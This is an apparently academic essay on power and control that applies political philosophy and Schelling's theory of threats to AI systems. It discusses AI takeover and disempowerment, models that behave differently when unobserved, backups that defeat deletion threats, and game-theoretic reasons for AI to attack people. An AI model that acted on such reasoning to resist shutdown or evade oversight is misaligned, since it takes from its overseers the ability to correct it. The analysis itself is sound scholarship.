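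In *On Violence* (1970), Hannah Arendt argued that power belongs to people who act together and lasts only as long as they stay together, while violence relies on implements. A gunman may get instant obedience, but she would not call that power. The sentry whose threat succeeds therefore has power according to Bachrach and Baratz, but only the means of violence according to Arendt. She thought that no government could last on violence alone, since even a tyrant needs police and informers who support him. She thought only robot soldiers might change this, because they could let one man kill whomever he pleased. Weber's point about staff leads to the same worry, since a ruler with a staff of machines would need engineering control over them and much less support from people.

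### Power over and power to

Power over another person differs from power to do something, such as mend an engine. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin, quoted in Social Theory Applied's *Social theory and the problem of power pt 2* (2013), says that power over others is relational, while a person may have the power to accomplish something alone. Peter Morriss bases his theory on "power to", which he treats as an ability that people have even when they are not using it, as a mechanic still has the ability to mend engines when she is asleep.

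Pamela Pansardi, in *Power to and power over* (2012), argues that "power to" and "power over" are aspects of a single concept of social power, because power to do things also refers to social relations. A shopkeeper's power to sell wine depends on the authority that licenses him and the customers who pay. *Some reflections on the power to/power over debate* (2017) discusses a reply in which Morriss defended the distinction. Pansardi is probably right about most of what interests political scientists, but the distinction is still useful for AI because one kind of power can grow while the other shrinks. A wholesaler whose AI agent becomes more capable may be able to get far more done each morning, even as the manager finds it harder to make the agent do anything in particular.

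### Shaping what someone wants

Steven Lukes divided the study of power into three dimensions in *Power: A Radical View* (1974). In the first, which he associated with Dahl, A wins open disputes with B. The second comes from Bachrach and Baratz, who pointed out that powerful people can restrict politics to "safe" issues, so that some disputes never reach a decision. In Lukes's third dimension, A shapes what B wants, so B does what suits A without complaint. Lukes still counts this as power because it works against B's real interests, even if B never notices.

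Training a model's preferences can shift power from the person who instructs it to the company that trains it. Suppose the purchasing agent keeps to the €2,000 limit in 95 of every 100 large purchases when its instructions contain the limit, and in 60 when they don't, so the manager's instruction has an M of 0.35. The company that built the agent then retrains it to prefer small orders, after which it keeps to the limit 94 times in 100 without the instruction and 95 times with it. The manager gets the result she wants as often as before, but the M of her instruction has dropped to 0.01. Most of the power now lies with the company, because its retraining raised the rate without the instruction from 60 to 94 in 100. As in Lukes's third dimension, an observer who looked only for conflicts between the manager and the agent would miss the company's power.

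The resemblance is weaker for interests. Lukes describes people who already have interests and neglect them under someone else's influence. A newly created network of random numbers has no preferences, so its first training can't turn it against them. That training is more like bringing up a child, and Weber noted that parents and schools use their authority to form the character of the young. Retraining a model that already has settled preferences, and that produces arguments for keeping them, is closer to Lukes's case. Even then, someone would have to show that the model's preferences give it interests that people can harm.

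Bachrach and Baratz's categories don't settle the matter. They class manipulation as a kind of force, because a person who doesn't realise that a demand is being made of him has no choice to make. They write that manipulation involves a conflict of values, but their summary table classes it as involving none. They also discuss brainwashing like that in George Orwell's *1984*, where citizens have to love Big Brother as well as obey him. When it succeeds, they say, power turns into authority, since the victim now obeys because the command agrees with his own values. A developer who trains a model to accept shutdown gladly aims for the same result, though it may not be possible to wrong a model.

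### Power that nobody uses

For Bachrach and Baratz, A has power over B only if B actually gives way. For the philosopher Philip Pettit, A dominates B by having an uncontrolled power to interfere in B's choices, meaning a power that B has no way to check, even if A never uses it. A slave with a kind master may go for years without interference, but the master still dominates him, because the slave lives as he likes only with the master's permission.

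Dahl's formula could measure the master's power, since it compares what the slave would do with and without an order, but it doesn't show whether anyone can hold the master to account. A tax office also interferes with people, but they can appeal to a court or vote for another government, and Pettit thinks that interference does not dominate people who control it.

Unused power matters whether people hold it over AI or AI holds it over people. A manager who never cancels an order may still have good control of her agent, provided she could cancel one if needed. An AI system that could override people at will would dominate them in Pettit's sense even if it never did so.

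### Three ways for people to lose power to AI

The philosopher Adam Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, uses this literature to ask what people would lose if AI systems seized power. He assumes for the sake of argument that these systems gain a great deal of power and do not care whether people flourish, though he guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably. He distinguishes three kinds of loss, which need not occur together.

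| Form | What it means for people | A case without the worst of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Domination | AI systems have illegitimate power over them | A rich AI system hires people to serve its own ends and pays them well |
| Incapacitation | They can no longer build flourishing lives | An AI system takes the resources they need without giving anyone an order |
| Disenfranchisement | They lose their influence over the course of civilisation | People run the Earth while AI systems run the rest of the galaxy |

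The first case is open to dispute. On one view, power over people doesn't dominate them if they benefit from it. Bales thinks the power still dominates them unless its holder uses it to benefit them, as a good basketball coach does with a team that has agreed to follow her.

Given these distinctions, AI systems could gain the power to do things without people losing power. The simple argument for alarm is that people will lose power because AI systems will gain it, and one side's gain is another's loss. That is true of domination, which requires someone to be dominated. But the usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that money and technology help with almost any goal, and that is power to do things. When a researcher cures cancer, both she and her patients gain this kind of power.

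Bales then looks for further premises that would complete the argument. An AI system might want power over people to use their labour or to stop them from switching it off. Both motives apply only if the system's capabilities fall within a range he calls the Goldilocks zone. A weak system couldn't overpower people, and an extremely strong one would have little use for their work and little to fear from them. The system would also have to gain more from force than from trade, which is often safer and takes fewer resources, as it does between countries.

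A system that simply took resources would not need to be in the Goldilocks zone. But it would probably leave people enough to live on, unless its goals covered vast scales of space and time and it could always use more resources. Bales finds the case for radical disempowerment fairly strong given all its assumptions, but considers the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative.

If a purchasing manager could no longer stop her agent, she would have lost control of it, but she would not yet have lost power to it in any of Bales's three senses.

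### Whether complete control is desirable

Nyholm argues that whether control is good depends on who is controlling whom, while people who write about AI risk tend to assume that more control is better. Many philosophers admire self-control for its own sake, and Kant thought it part of a person's inner worth. Controlling another adult is bad in itself, and slavery is the extreme case.

Nyholm argues that when an AI system pursues its user's goals, we can see it as an extension of the user's agency, so controlling it is a form of self-control. A hospital that keeps control of its AI systems shows a kind of virtue, while a person who loses control of one resembles a driver who got drunk before setting off. Controlling a robot that was a person, or that represented one, would be different. Nyholm doubts that robots will ever have minds like ours, so he puts more weight on representation. He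 finds complete control over a very lifelike robot objectionable, even if the robot feels nothing, because it would symbolise one person's complete control over another.

This leads to a dilemma, because giving up control of such a robot might be dangerous. Nyholm advises us not to build humanoid robots without a very strong reason, or at least to control them in a way that acknowledges how wrong it would be to treat people like that.

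The philosopher Daniela Vacek replies that nobody should want complete control. Even a jealous partner who wants to decide what someone wears and whom they meet does not want to manage their breathing. Complete control of an AI would defeat the purpose of using it, since a purchasing manager who dictated every detail of every order would get little out of having an agent. Vacek argues that people reasonably want considerable control, meaning control that is extensive and robust enough for the situation.

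Vacek accepts that considerable control is still enough to raise Nyholm's dilemma, so her main objection is to his claim about people. Parents, teachers, generals and heads of research projects have considerable control over others and would do their jobs badly without it. Their roles also limit this control. An employer may check an employee's work but may not interfere with her religion. Vacek suggests similar limits for robots, based on what each robot is for, but leaves open whether controlling a humanoid robot is more like being a reasonable employer or a toxic partner.

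Her examples show that control over another person isn't always wrong, but they are less reassuring about a robot that really was a person. An employee can resign or go to court, and her employer can't rewrite her values overnight, whereas a developer can retrain a model that has no way to leave or appeal. In Pettit's terms, the developer's power over the model is uncontrolled, at least by the model. This would be a serious wrong if the model had interests of its own. If the robot only represents a person, as Nyholm thinks more likely, limiting control to the robot's purpose seems to answer most of his worry. The wholesaler's agent has no face or body, and on Nyholm's account the manager who closely controls it is mostly exercising the firm's self-control.

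## Control by credible threat

Under the threat definition, a credible penalty is enough for control if it makes obeying the better option. A shopkeeper who chains her bicycles to a rail controls where they are. If her cameras make thieves expect prison, she also has some control over the thieves.

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) analysed a threat as a conditional commitment, in which the threatener decides in advance how she will respond if the other party does a certain thing. A threat can therefore work only before the other party acts.

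Schelling used the word "threat" only for responses that the threatener would rather not carry out. If a householder tells a trespasser that she will call the police, she is giving him a warning, because she would want to call them anyway. If she says she will shoot him, she is making a threat, because she would presumably prefer not to. The threat definition of control covers both cases, but a threat in Schelling's sense is harder to make credible.

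A threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the person who makes it more than its target. Schelling imagines a man at breakfast who threatens to blow his own brains out over his companion's new suit unless he gets the last slice of toast. If the companion knows that the man has left himself no choice but to carry out the threat, the man gets the toast. Threats of war, strikes and lawsuits often work the same way, and both sides suffer heavily if they fail.

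The philosopher Robert Nozick asked in his 1969 essay "Coercion" when a threat coerces someone. E-IR's *Can Offers Ever Restrict Freedom?* lists his first conditions. For P to coerce Q into not doing A, P must knowingly threaten to do something if Q does A, the threat must make doing A substantially less attractive to Q than not doing it, and P must intend the threat to stop Q. Nozick also required that Q know about the threat. Suppose a guard shouts "One more step and you're dead!", meaning that he will shoot, and a walker stops because he thinks there is a cliff edge ahead. The guard hasn't coerced the walker, because the walker didn't know he was being threatened. Ice on a road makes speeding less attractive, but it doesn't coerce drivers because nobody put it there to slow them down.

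### When the target will comply

A threat can succeed only if the target understands the demand, believes the threat, dislikes the penalty and can comply. A no-parking sign fails with a tourist who can't read it, a resident who knows that wardens never come, a millionaire who doesn't mind the fine, and a driver whose car has broken down next to it.

Even when all four conditions hold, the penalty has to be large enough. Suppose complying would cost B an amount c and the penalty would cost B an amount L. B expects the penalty with probability p₁ after defiance and p₀ after compliance. On average, then, defying costs p₁L and complying costs c + p₀L. If B cares only about these averages, B does better to comply when

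c < L(p₁ − p₀).

Suppose B loses 30 by complying, and the probability of a penalty of 100 is 0.5 if B defies and 0.1 if B complies. The right-hand side is then 100 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 40, which exceeds 30, so B complies. B's expected loss is 40 from complying and 50 from defying. If A cuts the penalty to 20, the right-hand side falls to 8 and B defies, because the expected loss is now 32 from complying and only 10 from defying. With these probabilities, B is better off complying only if the penalty exceeds 75.

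The threat's effect also depends on p₀, the probability that B is penalized after complying. If A punishes carelessly, so that p₀ rises to 0.3, the right-hand side drops from 40 to 20 and B defies even though the penalty is still 100. If B is as likely to be penalized for complying as for defying, no penalty is large enough to make B comply. A threat therefore has to include a promise not to punish those who comply. Schelling gives the example of a government that wants spies to give themselves up. Threatening to hunt them down won't bring them in unless the government also offers immunity to those who come forward.

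The gap between the two probabilities also depends on what A can observe. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling advised attaching threats to visible acts, even if those acts don't matter in themselves. A law may have to punish people for carrying weapons because the police can detect this more easily than they can prevent the weapons' use. Someone who wants to stop a man from kicking a dog should threaten him with a small punishment for each step he takes towards it.

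### Why a target might not believe the threat

Suppose the wholesaler's purchasing manager tells her agent that she will suspend its login for a month if it places any order above €2,000. If it overspends in early December, suspending it won't bring the money back, and she will have to do all the buying by hand. An agent that works this out has good reason to put the chance of suspension near zero.

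The same problem affects every threat that would also hurt the threatener if she carried it out. The threat is meant to prevent an act, and once the act has happened, carrying out the threat only adds to the damage. The target can see this in advance. Schelling's remedy is for the threatener to commit herself, which means changing her situation so that she would carry out the threat. She can stake her reputation on it, sign a contract with a third party, or hand the punishment over to someone whose job depends on inflicting it. She can also leave herself no choice, as a driver does by going too fast to stop. Another driver who sees this has to give way. Loopholes weaken a commitment because the target will expect the threatener to use them.

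One of Schelling's examples comes from a nineteenth-century history of India. Bards in Gujarat carried large sums in bullion through country where even a strong escort could not have protected it. If robbers approached, the bard threatened to wound himself and finally to stab himself in the heart. Bards sometimes carried out the threat, and the disgrace of causing a bard's death usually made robbers give way.

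The manager could commit herself by having the ordering system suspend the login after any order above €2,000, with no way for her to override it. Unlike the monthly cap, this rule lets the order through, so it prevents overspending only if the agent takes the suspension into account before ordering.

A firm commitment hurts the person who made it if the threat fails. Suppose the manager gains 1 when the threat works and loses 10 when she has to suspend the agent, and there is a 20 percent chance that the agent overspends regardless, perhaps because it misreads an invoice. If she is certain to suspend it for overspending, the threat's expected value to her is 0.8 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2, which is worse than making no threat.

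She could instead have the system suspend the agent in only a quarter of cases, chosen at random. The threat is then worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.25 × 10 = 0.3. It can still deter the agent. Suppose the agent gains 1 by overspending without a suspension and loses 4 if it gets one. Its average result from overspending is 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 4 = −0.25, so it does better to obey. In general, as Schelling shows, if the target gains 1 by getting away with defiance and loses X when punished, a threat that the threatener carries out with probability π deters when

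0 > (1 − π) − πX, or π > 1/(1 + X).

This is the earlier condition with a loss of 1 from complying, a penalty of 1 + X and no risk of punishment for those who comply. X is 4, so any probability of punishment above a fifth is enough, and the manager does best to keep it just above that level. A shorter suspension would have much the same effect as a less likely one. The calculation assumes that the 20 percent chance of failure stays the same whatever the size of the threat, which Schelling admits is a special case.

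### Whether AI systems understand, believe and can comply

A language model can meet the understanding condition more easily than the other three. It can read a demand in plain words and work out what would violate it. Simpler systems can't, which protects them from threats. Schelling points out that a person who can't grasp a threat, or can convincingly pretend not to, may discourage others from making one.

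Getting the agent to believe a threat is harder. Anyone who can type into its instructions can threaten it, and it usually has no way to check whether they mean it. Schelling thought that people can build a reputation by carrying out small threats first, but an agent that starts each day with no memory can't learn from yesterday's suspension. The manager could put a record of past suspensions in its instructions, but the agent would have to take her word for that too. A developer might do better by publishing a policy and keeping to it for years, so that the record appears in later models' training data.

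Whether a system can comply depends on what is demanded of it. If the manager threatens to suspend the agent whenever the firm runs out of coffee filters, and every supplier is out of stock, the agent will be suspended whatever it does. A threat can't improve a system's performance if the system is already doing as well as it can.

Most of the penalties that developers apply to models during training aren't threats. In reinforcement learning, a scoring process rates a model's outputs, and the training procedure changes the numbers inside the model to make low-scoring outputs less likely. This can work even if the model never anticipates its score. It becomes more like a threat if the model foresees the score and changes its behaviour to avoid a low one. The model might then behave differently if it believes nobody is scoring it, because p₁ would be lower.

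A system that gives in to threats may give in to threats from the wrong people. A supplier could email the purchasing agent and threaten to stop deliveries unless the agent doubles its order. Schelling describes a rule at Yale that prevented instructors from changing a grade once it was on record, which protected them from students' threats because they could not do what a student demanded. The wholesaler's monthly cap protects the agent in the same way.

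### Threatening language models in an experiment

Many users have added threats or tips to their prompts to try to get better answers, and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin has said that models tend to do better when threatened. In *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested threats and tips on five models: Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini. They used 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry from the GPQA Diamond benchmark, on which people with doctorates in the relevant field score about 65 percent. They also used 100 engineering questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, each with ten possible answers.

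Each model answered every question 25 times under each of nine conditions, including a plain baseline. The threats were to punch the model, report it to HR, kick a puppy, or shut the model down and replace it. The shutdown threat was written as a forwarded email. Two prompts offered tips, one of a thousand dollars and the other of a trillion. Another prompt said the answer mattered to the user's career, and the longest cast the model as someone who needed money for their mother's cancer treatment and would earn a billion dollars for good work.

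None of the prompts helped consistently. Meincke and colleagues tested eight variations on five models, which gave 40 comparisons with the baseline on each benchmark. They found 5 statistically significant differences on GPQA and 10 on MMLU-Pro, some of them for the worse. At the usual 5 percent threshold, chance alone would produce about 2 in 40, so the wording probably had some effect. The shutdown email sharply reduced both Gemini models' scores on MMLU-Pro because the models responded to the email instead of answering the question. The cancer prompt raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on that benchmark by nearly 10 percentage points but had no comparable effect on the other models. Accuracy on individual questions rose by as much as 36 points or fell by as much as 35, with no reliable way to predict which questions a prompt would help with.

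This is good evidence against threatening a model to make it better at physics. It is much weaker evidence about whether threats can make a model obey, because the tests measured ability. Frightening a student won't supply an exam answer the student doesn't know, and the models were probably already trying to answer correctly in the baseline condition. The threats were also hard to believe, since a model can't be punched. The email threatened shutdown unless the model answered correctly in all 100 trials, so on a hard question the model would probably face shutdown however hard it tried. That would make p₁ and p₀ nearly equal in the compliance condition.

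A better test would use a task that the model can do but often doesn't, such as keeping single orders under €2,000 when a larger one would be cheaper. The tester could state the limit in every run, add a threat in half of them, and compare how often the model kept to the limit with and without it. She could also vary the stated chance of a penalty. If the model obeyed as often at 1 percent as at 90 percent, it would be treating the threat as a sign that the limit mattered, rather than weighing the penalty against the savings from a larger order. The newest of the five models dates from April 2025, so the benchmark results may not hold for later ones.

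### Punishing something that has backups

Even if an AI system understands a threat, believes it and can comply, it may have no reason to mind the penalty. In *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (2019) described challenging his students to specify a robot that could sign a binding contract on its own behalf rather than its owner's. He thought that such a robot, like Superman, would be too invulnerable to make a credible promise. Locking it up for breaking its word would hardly inconvenience it, and taking it apart wouldn't kill it if its software and data survived. He thought backups would change human morality too, since a person whose mind was backed up could be restored after a fatal fall.

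Dennett saw this as a reason to build intelligent tools instead of artificial colleagues. Rudnick (2019), in *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*, applies the same point to control, arguing that people can't kill an AI system that has copies of its mind in many places, and can't imprison it unless it wants to be imprisoned.

People can delete copies, though, and Dennett allows for this, since he says only that dismantling isn't killing if the information survives. Whether a threat of deletion works depends on how many copies there are and who can reach them. Take the earlier example, with a penalty of 100 and a compliance cost of 30, and let the penalty be deletion, which hurts the system only if every copy goes. Suppose the controller has a 90 percent chance of finding each copy, independently of the others. The right-hand side of the compliance condition, which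 was 40, falls to 36 with one copy, 32.4 with two and 29.2 with three. With three copies it is below the compliance cost, so the system does better by defying the controller. Real searches are unlikely to be independent, because a controller who finds one copy may find the rest in the same place. If the developer holds every copy on its own servers, backups don't protect the system from the developer.

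Another reply is that a penalty can frustrate a system's goals without destroying the system. Dennett concedes that confinement would matter to a robot built with a wanderlust it could neither ignore nor switch off, though he expects a cunning robot to find a way round this. *Consciousness Not Needed* (2019), a commentary on his argument from the blog Conscious Entities, makes a similar exception for machines with a built-in pain function. But a penalty doesn't have to cause pain or even boredom. If the purchasing agent acts to keep the shelves full, losing its login stops it from doing so, and backups stored on a disk can't place orders. The threat of losing its login therefore gives the agent a reason to obey, whether or not it feels anything. Copies do help the agent if one is running somewhere with its own login.

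To control an AI system by threat, the controller needs it to want one thing that she can withhold, but its other wants can be completely unlike hers. An employer can dock the pay of a clerk who cares nothing for the firm. Rudnick would answer that getting an AI to want something is the control problem itself, so the threat assumes that someone has already solved it. This overstates what the threat requires. Two other difficulties are more serious. A system able to edit its own goals might remove the want that the threat depends on. A system with a strong enough reason to fear shutdown also has a reason to prevent it, which conflicts with the aim of having it accept shutdown.

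### Destroying and threatening to destroy

In *On the Prerequisite of Control*, a preprint by an independent researcher, Kurka (2025) argues that control is meaningful only if the controller can irreversibly disable or destroy what it controls. Kurka infers that any safety based on control implies a "latent right to kill". The preprint then applies the same reasoning to people and finally to children, where its ethical implications become clear.

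Destroying something and threatening to destroy it have different effects. Deleting the purchasing agent stops it from overspending, but only the expectation of deletion could make it order napkins at a better price. That expectation can exist without the ability to delete. The agent may obey a manager who falsely claims that she can delete it, but her ability to do so gives it no reason to obey if she keeps that ability secret. If the firm plans to delete the agent on 31 December regardless of how it behaves, the firm's power to destroy it is complete but gives it no reason to behave in the meantime.

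Kurka's claim is partly true. Small penalties often depend on larger ones, as when someone pays a parking fine because refusing would eventually bring bailiffs. If a system can defy every penalty and nobody can stop it, threats won't control it. But stopping a system can be reversible. The manager can revoke the agent's login today and restore it on Monday. Parents control their children's bedtimes without any thought of destroying them, which is better evidence against the premise that control requires the capacity to destroy than it is for a right to kill. Even if the premise were true, the capacity to destroy wouldn't create a right to do so, just as a prison guard with a rifle has no right to kill prisoners who obey him.

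### Offers and trade

A controller can also reward obedience. If the reward is worth R to B, and B expects it with probability q₁ after complying and q₀ after defying, B does better by complying when c < R(q₁ − q₀). This condition has the same form as the one for a threat, but Schelling points out that a promise is costly when it succeeds, whereas a threat is costly when it fails. If B obeys 95 times in 100, the controller pays a reward 95 times but would impose a penalty only 5 times. A reward twice as large as necessary wastes half the money, but an oversized penalty costs nothing extra as long as B obeys and nobody imposes it by accident.

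It isn't always clear whether a proposal is a threat or an offer. Nozick described a slave owner who beats his slave every morning and one day proposes not to if the slave does as he asks. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with how the slave ought to be treated. According to the course handout *Coercion* (2026), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt objected to using what usually happens as the standard, because a merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before without threatening them. The same question arises if a developer normally deletes a model's working memory after each task and proposes to keep it when the model obeys. Compared with what usually happens, this is an offer. It would be a threat only if the developer owed the model its memory. The answer doesn't affect whether the proposal works, but it matters to whether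 the developer is doing anything wrong.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein base a proposal for AI safety on offers to AI systems. They consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that could pursue long-term plans in the world about as well as people can, and they expect such systems to have goals that conflict with ours by default. They argue that the result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best to disable or destroy the other permanently, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace.

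Some invented payoffs show the structure. The first number in each cell is the people's payoff and the second is the AI system's.

| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **People keep the peace** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **People attack** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI system doesn't attack, people get a payoff of 4 by attacking and 3 by not attacking. If it attacks, they get 1 by attacking and 0 by not attacking. Attacking is better for them either way, and the same is true for the AI system, so both attack and get 1 each.

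Salib and Goldstein propose to change the payoffs by giving AI systems the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, as companies can. They think a right against needless harm, like those that some animals have, would do little. Economic rights would let people and AI systems make many small trades, and over the long run both would gain far more from trade than from war. Suppose trade adds 2 to each side's payoff when both keep the peace. Each then gets 5 from peace and only 4 from attacking a peaceful partner, so neither has a reason to attack first.

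This also answers part of Dennett's puzzle about the robot and the contract. Schelling observed that companies benefit from what he called the right to be sued, because nobody would lend to a company they couldn't take to court. An AI system with property that a court could take, or with valuable future trade, would have something to lose by cheating, however many backups it had. According to an announcement of Salib's talk at the University of Toronto, basic private law rights are a prerequisite for any law that imposes duties directly on AGIs. The AI system's right to sue would matter too, because a developer that could break its promises without consequence would have trouble getting the system to believe them.

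The argument has two weak points. First, peace in the example is stable only if each side expects the other to keep it. A side that expects an attack still does better to attack, since it gets 1 rather than 0. Starting with small trades should help. Schelling imagines two people who each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Either might cheat if the other paid first, but if they split the sum into many small payments, neither ever has to risk more than one payment. Second, the gains from trade may not last. If an AI system became so capable that people's work was worth little to it, trade might add only 0.5 to its payoff from peace. It would then get 3.5 from peace and 4 from attacking, so it would again have a reason to attack. Salib and Goldstein accept that conflict could break out in many ways even with these rights in place.

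Under the threat definition, trade would also give people and AI systems some control over each other. People could threaten to stop dealing with a system that misbehaved, but the system could make the same threat to them, and its threat would be stronger the more useful its work became. A wholesaler and its main supplier already have this kind of control over each other.

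## Control as the ability to bring about chosen outcomes

Under the capability definition, a controller has control if it can get the result it wants, whatever the means. A wholesaler that threatens to drop its supplier, for example, wants its napkins on time and would be just as happy to get them by asking. In *Elbow Room* (1984), a book about free will, Dennett proposed that A controls B if A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants. A motorist controls her car because she can bring it to any of the speeds and directions that cars normally have. She doesn't control the hill she is driving up, though it affects her speed.

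This definition resembles Kalman's controllability, but it describes a relation between B and a particular A, so a toddler at the wheel of the same car wouldn't control it.

### "Can", "normal range" and "wants"

Each of the three main terms in the definition makes control a matter of degree. For "can", the degree is how likely someone is to succeed if they try. An untrained passenger at the controls of an airliner might have a 2 percent chance of landing it, and a pilot well over 99 percent, even though both can land it in the sense that some sequence of movements within their reach would do so.

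Control also depends on what the person in control can find out. In a lecture, Dennett (2019) pointed out that a drone pilot on the ground relies on feedback about the effects of every push on the joystick. If the video arrives ten seconds late, the pilot has much less control, even with the same joystick. Dennett and the philosopher Keith Frankish were then working on a thought experiment that starts with such a drone and moves the pilot's controls on board step by step, until the only agent controlling the drone is the drone itself. The pilot's control would presumably shrink gradually, with no obvious point at which she lost it.

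The phrase "normal range" keeps Dennett's definition from being too strict, since a driver can control a car without being able to make it fly. But someone has to decide what is normal. Suppose a van can reach 150 kilometres an hour and its driver handles it well only up to 100. If a mechanic fits a limiter set at 100, she now controls the van in Dennett's sense, although she is no better at driving. Bostrom's capability control can work on an AI system in the same way, by limiting what the system can do. People can also narrow the range by redescribing it, without changing the system. A developer who says that a model is under control "in normal use" may have left out cases that worry other people.

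"Wants" has to cover more than what A wants now. A radio stuck on one station gives its owner what she wants as long as she likes that station, but she doesn't control it, because it would play the same station if she wanted another. Similarly, a purchasing agent that buys the cheapest napkins 99 times in 100 when the manager asks for them might have bought them anyway. Dahl would check this by subtracting the rate at which the agent buys them without being asked. Under Dennett's definition, the test is what the agent would buy if the manager wanted the second-cheapest napkins because the cheapest ones tear.

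More specific wants also require more control. A manager who wants 40 cases of a particular napkin on Thursday needs more control than one who only wants the shelves reasonably full, which thousands of different orders would achieve.

### Success that isn't luck

In *The contours of control*, Joshua Shepherd (2013) offers a way to measure an agent's ability to bring about a chosen outcome. He imagines Frankie, a terrible baseball player who shuts his eyes, intends to hit a home run, swings, and hits one. Frankie's intention caused the home run, but he had very little control over it.

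Shepherd shows what Frankie lacked by keeping the intention fixed and varying the circumstances. The pitch might be one mile an hour faster or an inch lower, or Frankie's muscles might be slightly more tired. Frankie would miss nearly every time. A good hitter would succeed much more often, because she can repeat the feat and adapt it. Shepherd defines a person's control with respect to an intention as her success rate across a large, well-chosen set of possible circumstances in which she has that intention and tries to carry it out.

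The success rate depends on what counts as success. In Shepherd's example, Bill throws 100 darts at a bullseye. He hits it 11 times, lands within an inch of it 46 times and within five inches 82 times. His control is 0.11, 0.46 or 0.82, depending on which distance counts as success. The rate also depends on the circumstances. An amateur may play well in his own pub with his own darts and badly anywhere else, while a professional plays well nearly everywhere. Shepherd calls the rate across varied surroundings "wide" control, and the rate when only the player's own condition varies "narrow" control. He doubts that a phrase like "Bill's total control" refers to anything precise. The same doubt applies to a claim that a company has its AI system under control, unless whoever makes the claim specifies the results and circumstances they mean.

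Shepherd's account also deals with successes that come about in the wrong way. In a case he takes from the philosopher Donald Davidson, Jones shoots at a man and misses, but the noise starts a stampede of pigs that tramples the man to death. Philosophers call this deviant causation, and they have found it hard to say what makes a cause deviant without mentioning control. Shepherd answers that a success comes about in the right way if it happens the way that person's successes normally do across the set of circumstances. Jones's success fails this test because his shots don't normally kill people by starting stampedes. Similarly, if a purchasing agent misreads "no more than 40 cases" as a product code and happens to order 40 cases, the manager gets an acceptable order only by luck.

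### Abilities that nobody uses, and abilities that vanish

The circumstances Shepherd refers to are possible ones, so a person can have control without ever using it. A guard may be able to stop a train with the emergency brake even if no one has pulled it in ten years. But she would lack evidence of this until somebody pulled the brake on wet rails and on a slope.

Kearns's *Control*, a one-page poster from Florida State University, gives a different definition, in which an agent controls a state of affairs to the degree that her wants or intentions cause it, in a non-deviant way, and make it probable. A tightrope walker controls his walk because his intention to cross causes him to cross and makes it likely that he will. This definition describes control that someone is exercising. If the purchasing manager reads Friday's list, approves of everything and cancels nothing, it isn't clear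 that her wishes caused any of the orders, although she could have stopped them. Shepherd's notion of having control is more useful for asking whether people can control an AI system, since most of the time nobody will need to intervene.

Some abilities, however, disappear just when people need them. A bank customer can withdraw all her savings on an ordinary day. But if she would want to do so only after hearing that the bank was failing, other customers would have heard it too, and the money would be gone before she reached the counter. The manager's power to revoke her agent's login could be like this. If an intruder takes over the ordering system and changes her password, she may be unable to revoke the login when she needs to, even if revoking it worked every time she tested it.

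Shepherd's measure addresses part of this problem, since it counts only occasions when someone tries. An ability that disappears whenever anyone tries to use it scores zero, even if it seems reliable the rest of the time. The customer's case requires more care in choosing the circumstances, because if most of them are quiet afternoons, she will appear to have nearly complete control over her savings.

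Pressure on the controller also matters. Shepherd describes Nic, a basketball player who makes 91 percent of his free throws but has missed his last three, and last week missed two that would have won the game. With the crowd screaming and the game depending on one shot, he misses again. Shepherd separates "hot" control, which people have when fears or desires get in their way, from "cold" control, which they have when nothing does. Nic tries his hardest, so his miss counts toward his success rate. If the purchasing manager can't bring herself to suspend the agent in December because she would have to do all the buying by hand, she never makes an attempt, and her case is left out of the success rate. A 100 percent success rate among people who pressed the stop button is weak evidence of control if most people who should have pressed it lost their nerve. Shepherd suggests treating control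 over one's own decisions as another kind of control, with its own success rate. Anyone assessing a shutdown procedure would need both rates.

### Why no single score will do

Kearns lists three ways control comes in degrees. Effectiveness is how reliably the controller gets the result, fineness is how small a difference she can make, and extent is how many things she controls. The tightrope walker does well on all three because he reliably makes tiny adjustments to many parts of his body and to the rope. Other controllers do well on one and badly on another. Kearns leaves open how to measure the degrees.

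Suppose the wholesaler can buy from ten suppliers, and its manager has two ways of telling the agent which one to use. She can type a request in plain words, which gets the agent to use the supplier she wants 60 percent of the time for nine of the ten. This never works for the tenth, which takes orders only by telephone. She can also pick from a menu, which works 99 percent of the time but lists only four of those nine suppliers.

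If she is equally likely to want each of the ten suppliers, typing gets her what she wants 0.9 × 0.6 = 54 percent of the time, and the menu 0.4 × 0.99 = 39.6 percent. If she instead wants one of the four suppliers on the menu 80 percent of the time, typing succeeds 58 percent of the time and the menu 79 percent. The menu works more often than typing when she wants one of its four suppliers more than about 56 percent of the time, assuming she wants each of the other six equally often.

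| What the manager cares about | Typing | Menu |
|---|---|---|
| Success when she wants each supplier equally often | 54% | 40% |
| Success when she wants a menu supplier 80% of the time | 58% | 79% |
| Number of suppliers she can get at least 95% of the time | 0 | 4 |
| Success with three tries, wanting each supplier equally often | 84% | 40% |

The last row assumes that failed attempts do no harm and that attempts are independent. If mistakes are easy to undo, unreliable control over many outcomes is very useful, because she can keep trying. But if a single wrong order would ruin the firm, she may care only about the third row.

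One method clearly gives more control than another if it is at least as reliable for every outcome and more reliable for some. A menu that listed all nine suppliers and still worked 99 percent of the time would give her more control than typing whatever she wanted. When neither method meets this test, the ranking depends on what the controller is likely to want and how bad failure would be. This can make it hard to say that people have more control over one AI system than over another. A model that reliably refuses a short list of dangerous requests differs from one that follows most instructions fairly well in much the same way that the shorter menu differs from typing.

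### When several people share control

So far, a single manager has been in control. Nyholm thinks a person would have maximum control if she had all five of his aspects of control in full, across the widest range of circumstances. In the wholesaler's case, two parties share these aspects unevenly.

| Nyholm's aspect | Purchasing manager | Company that built the model |
|---|---|---|
| It follows one's values or instructions | It reads her instructions every morning | It reflects the company's training |
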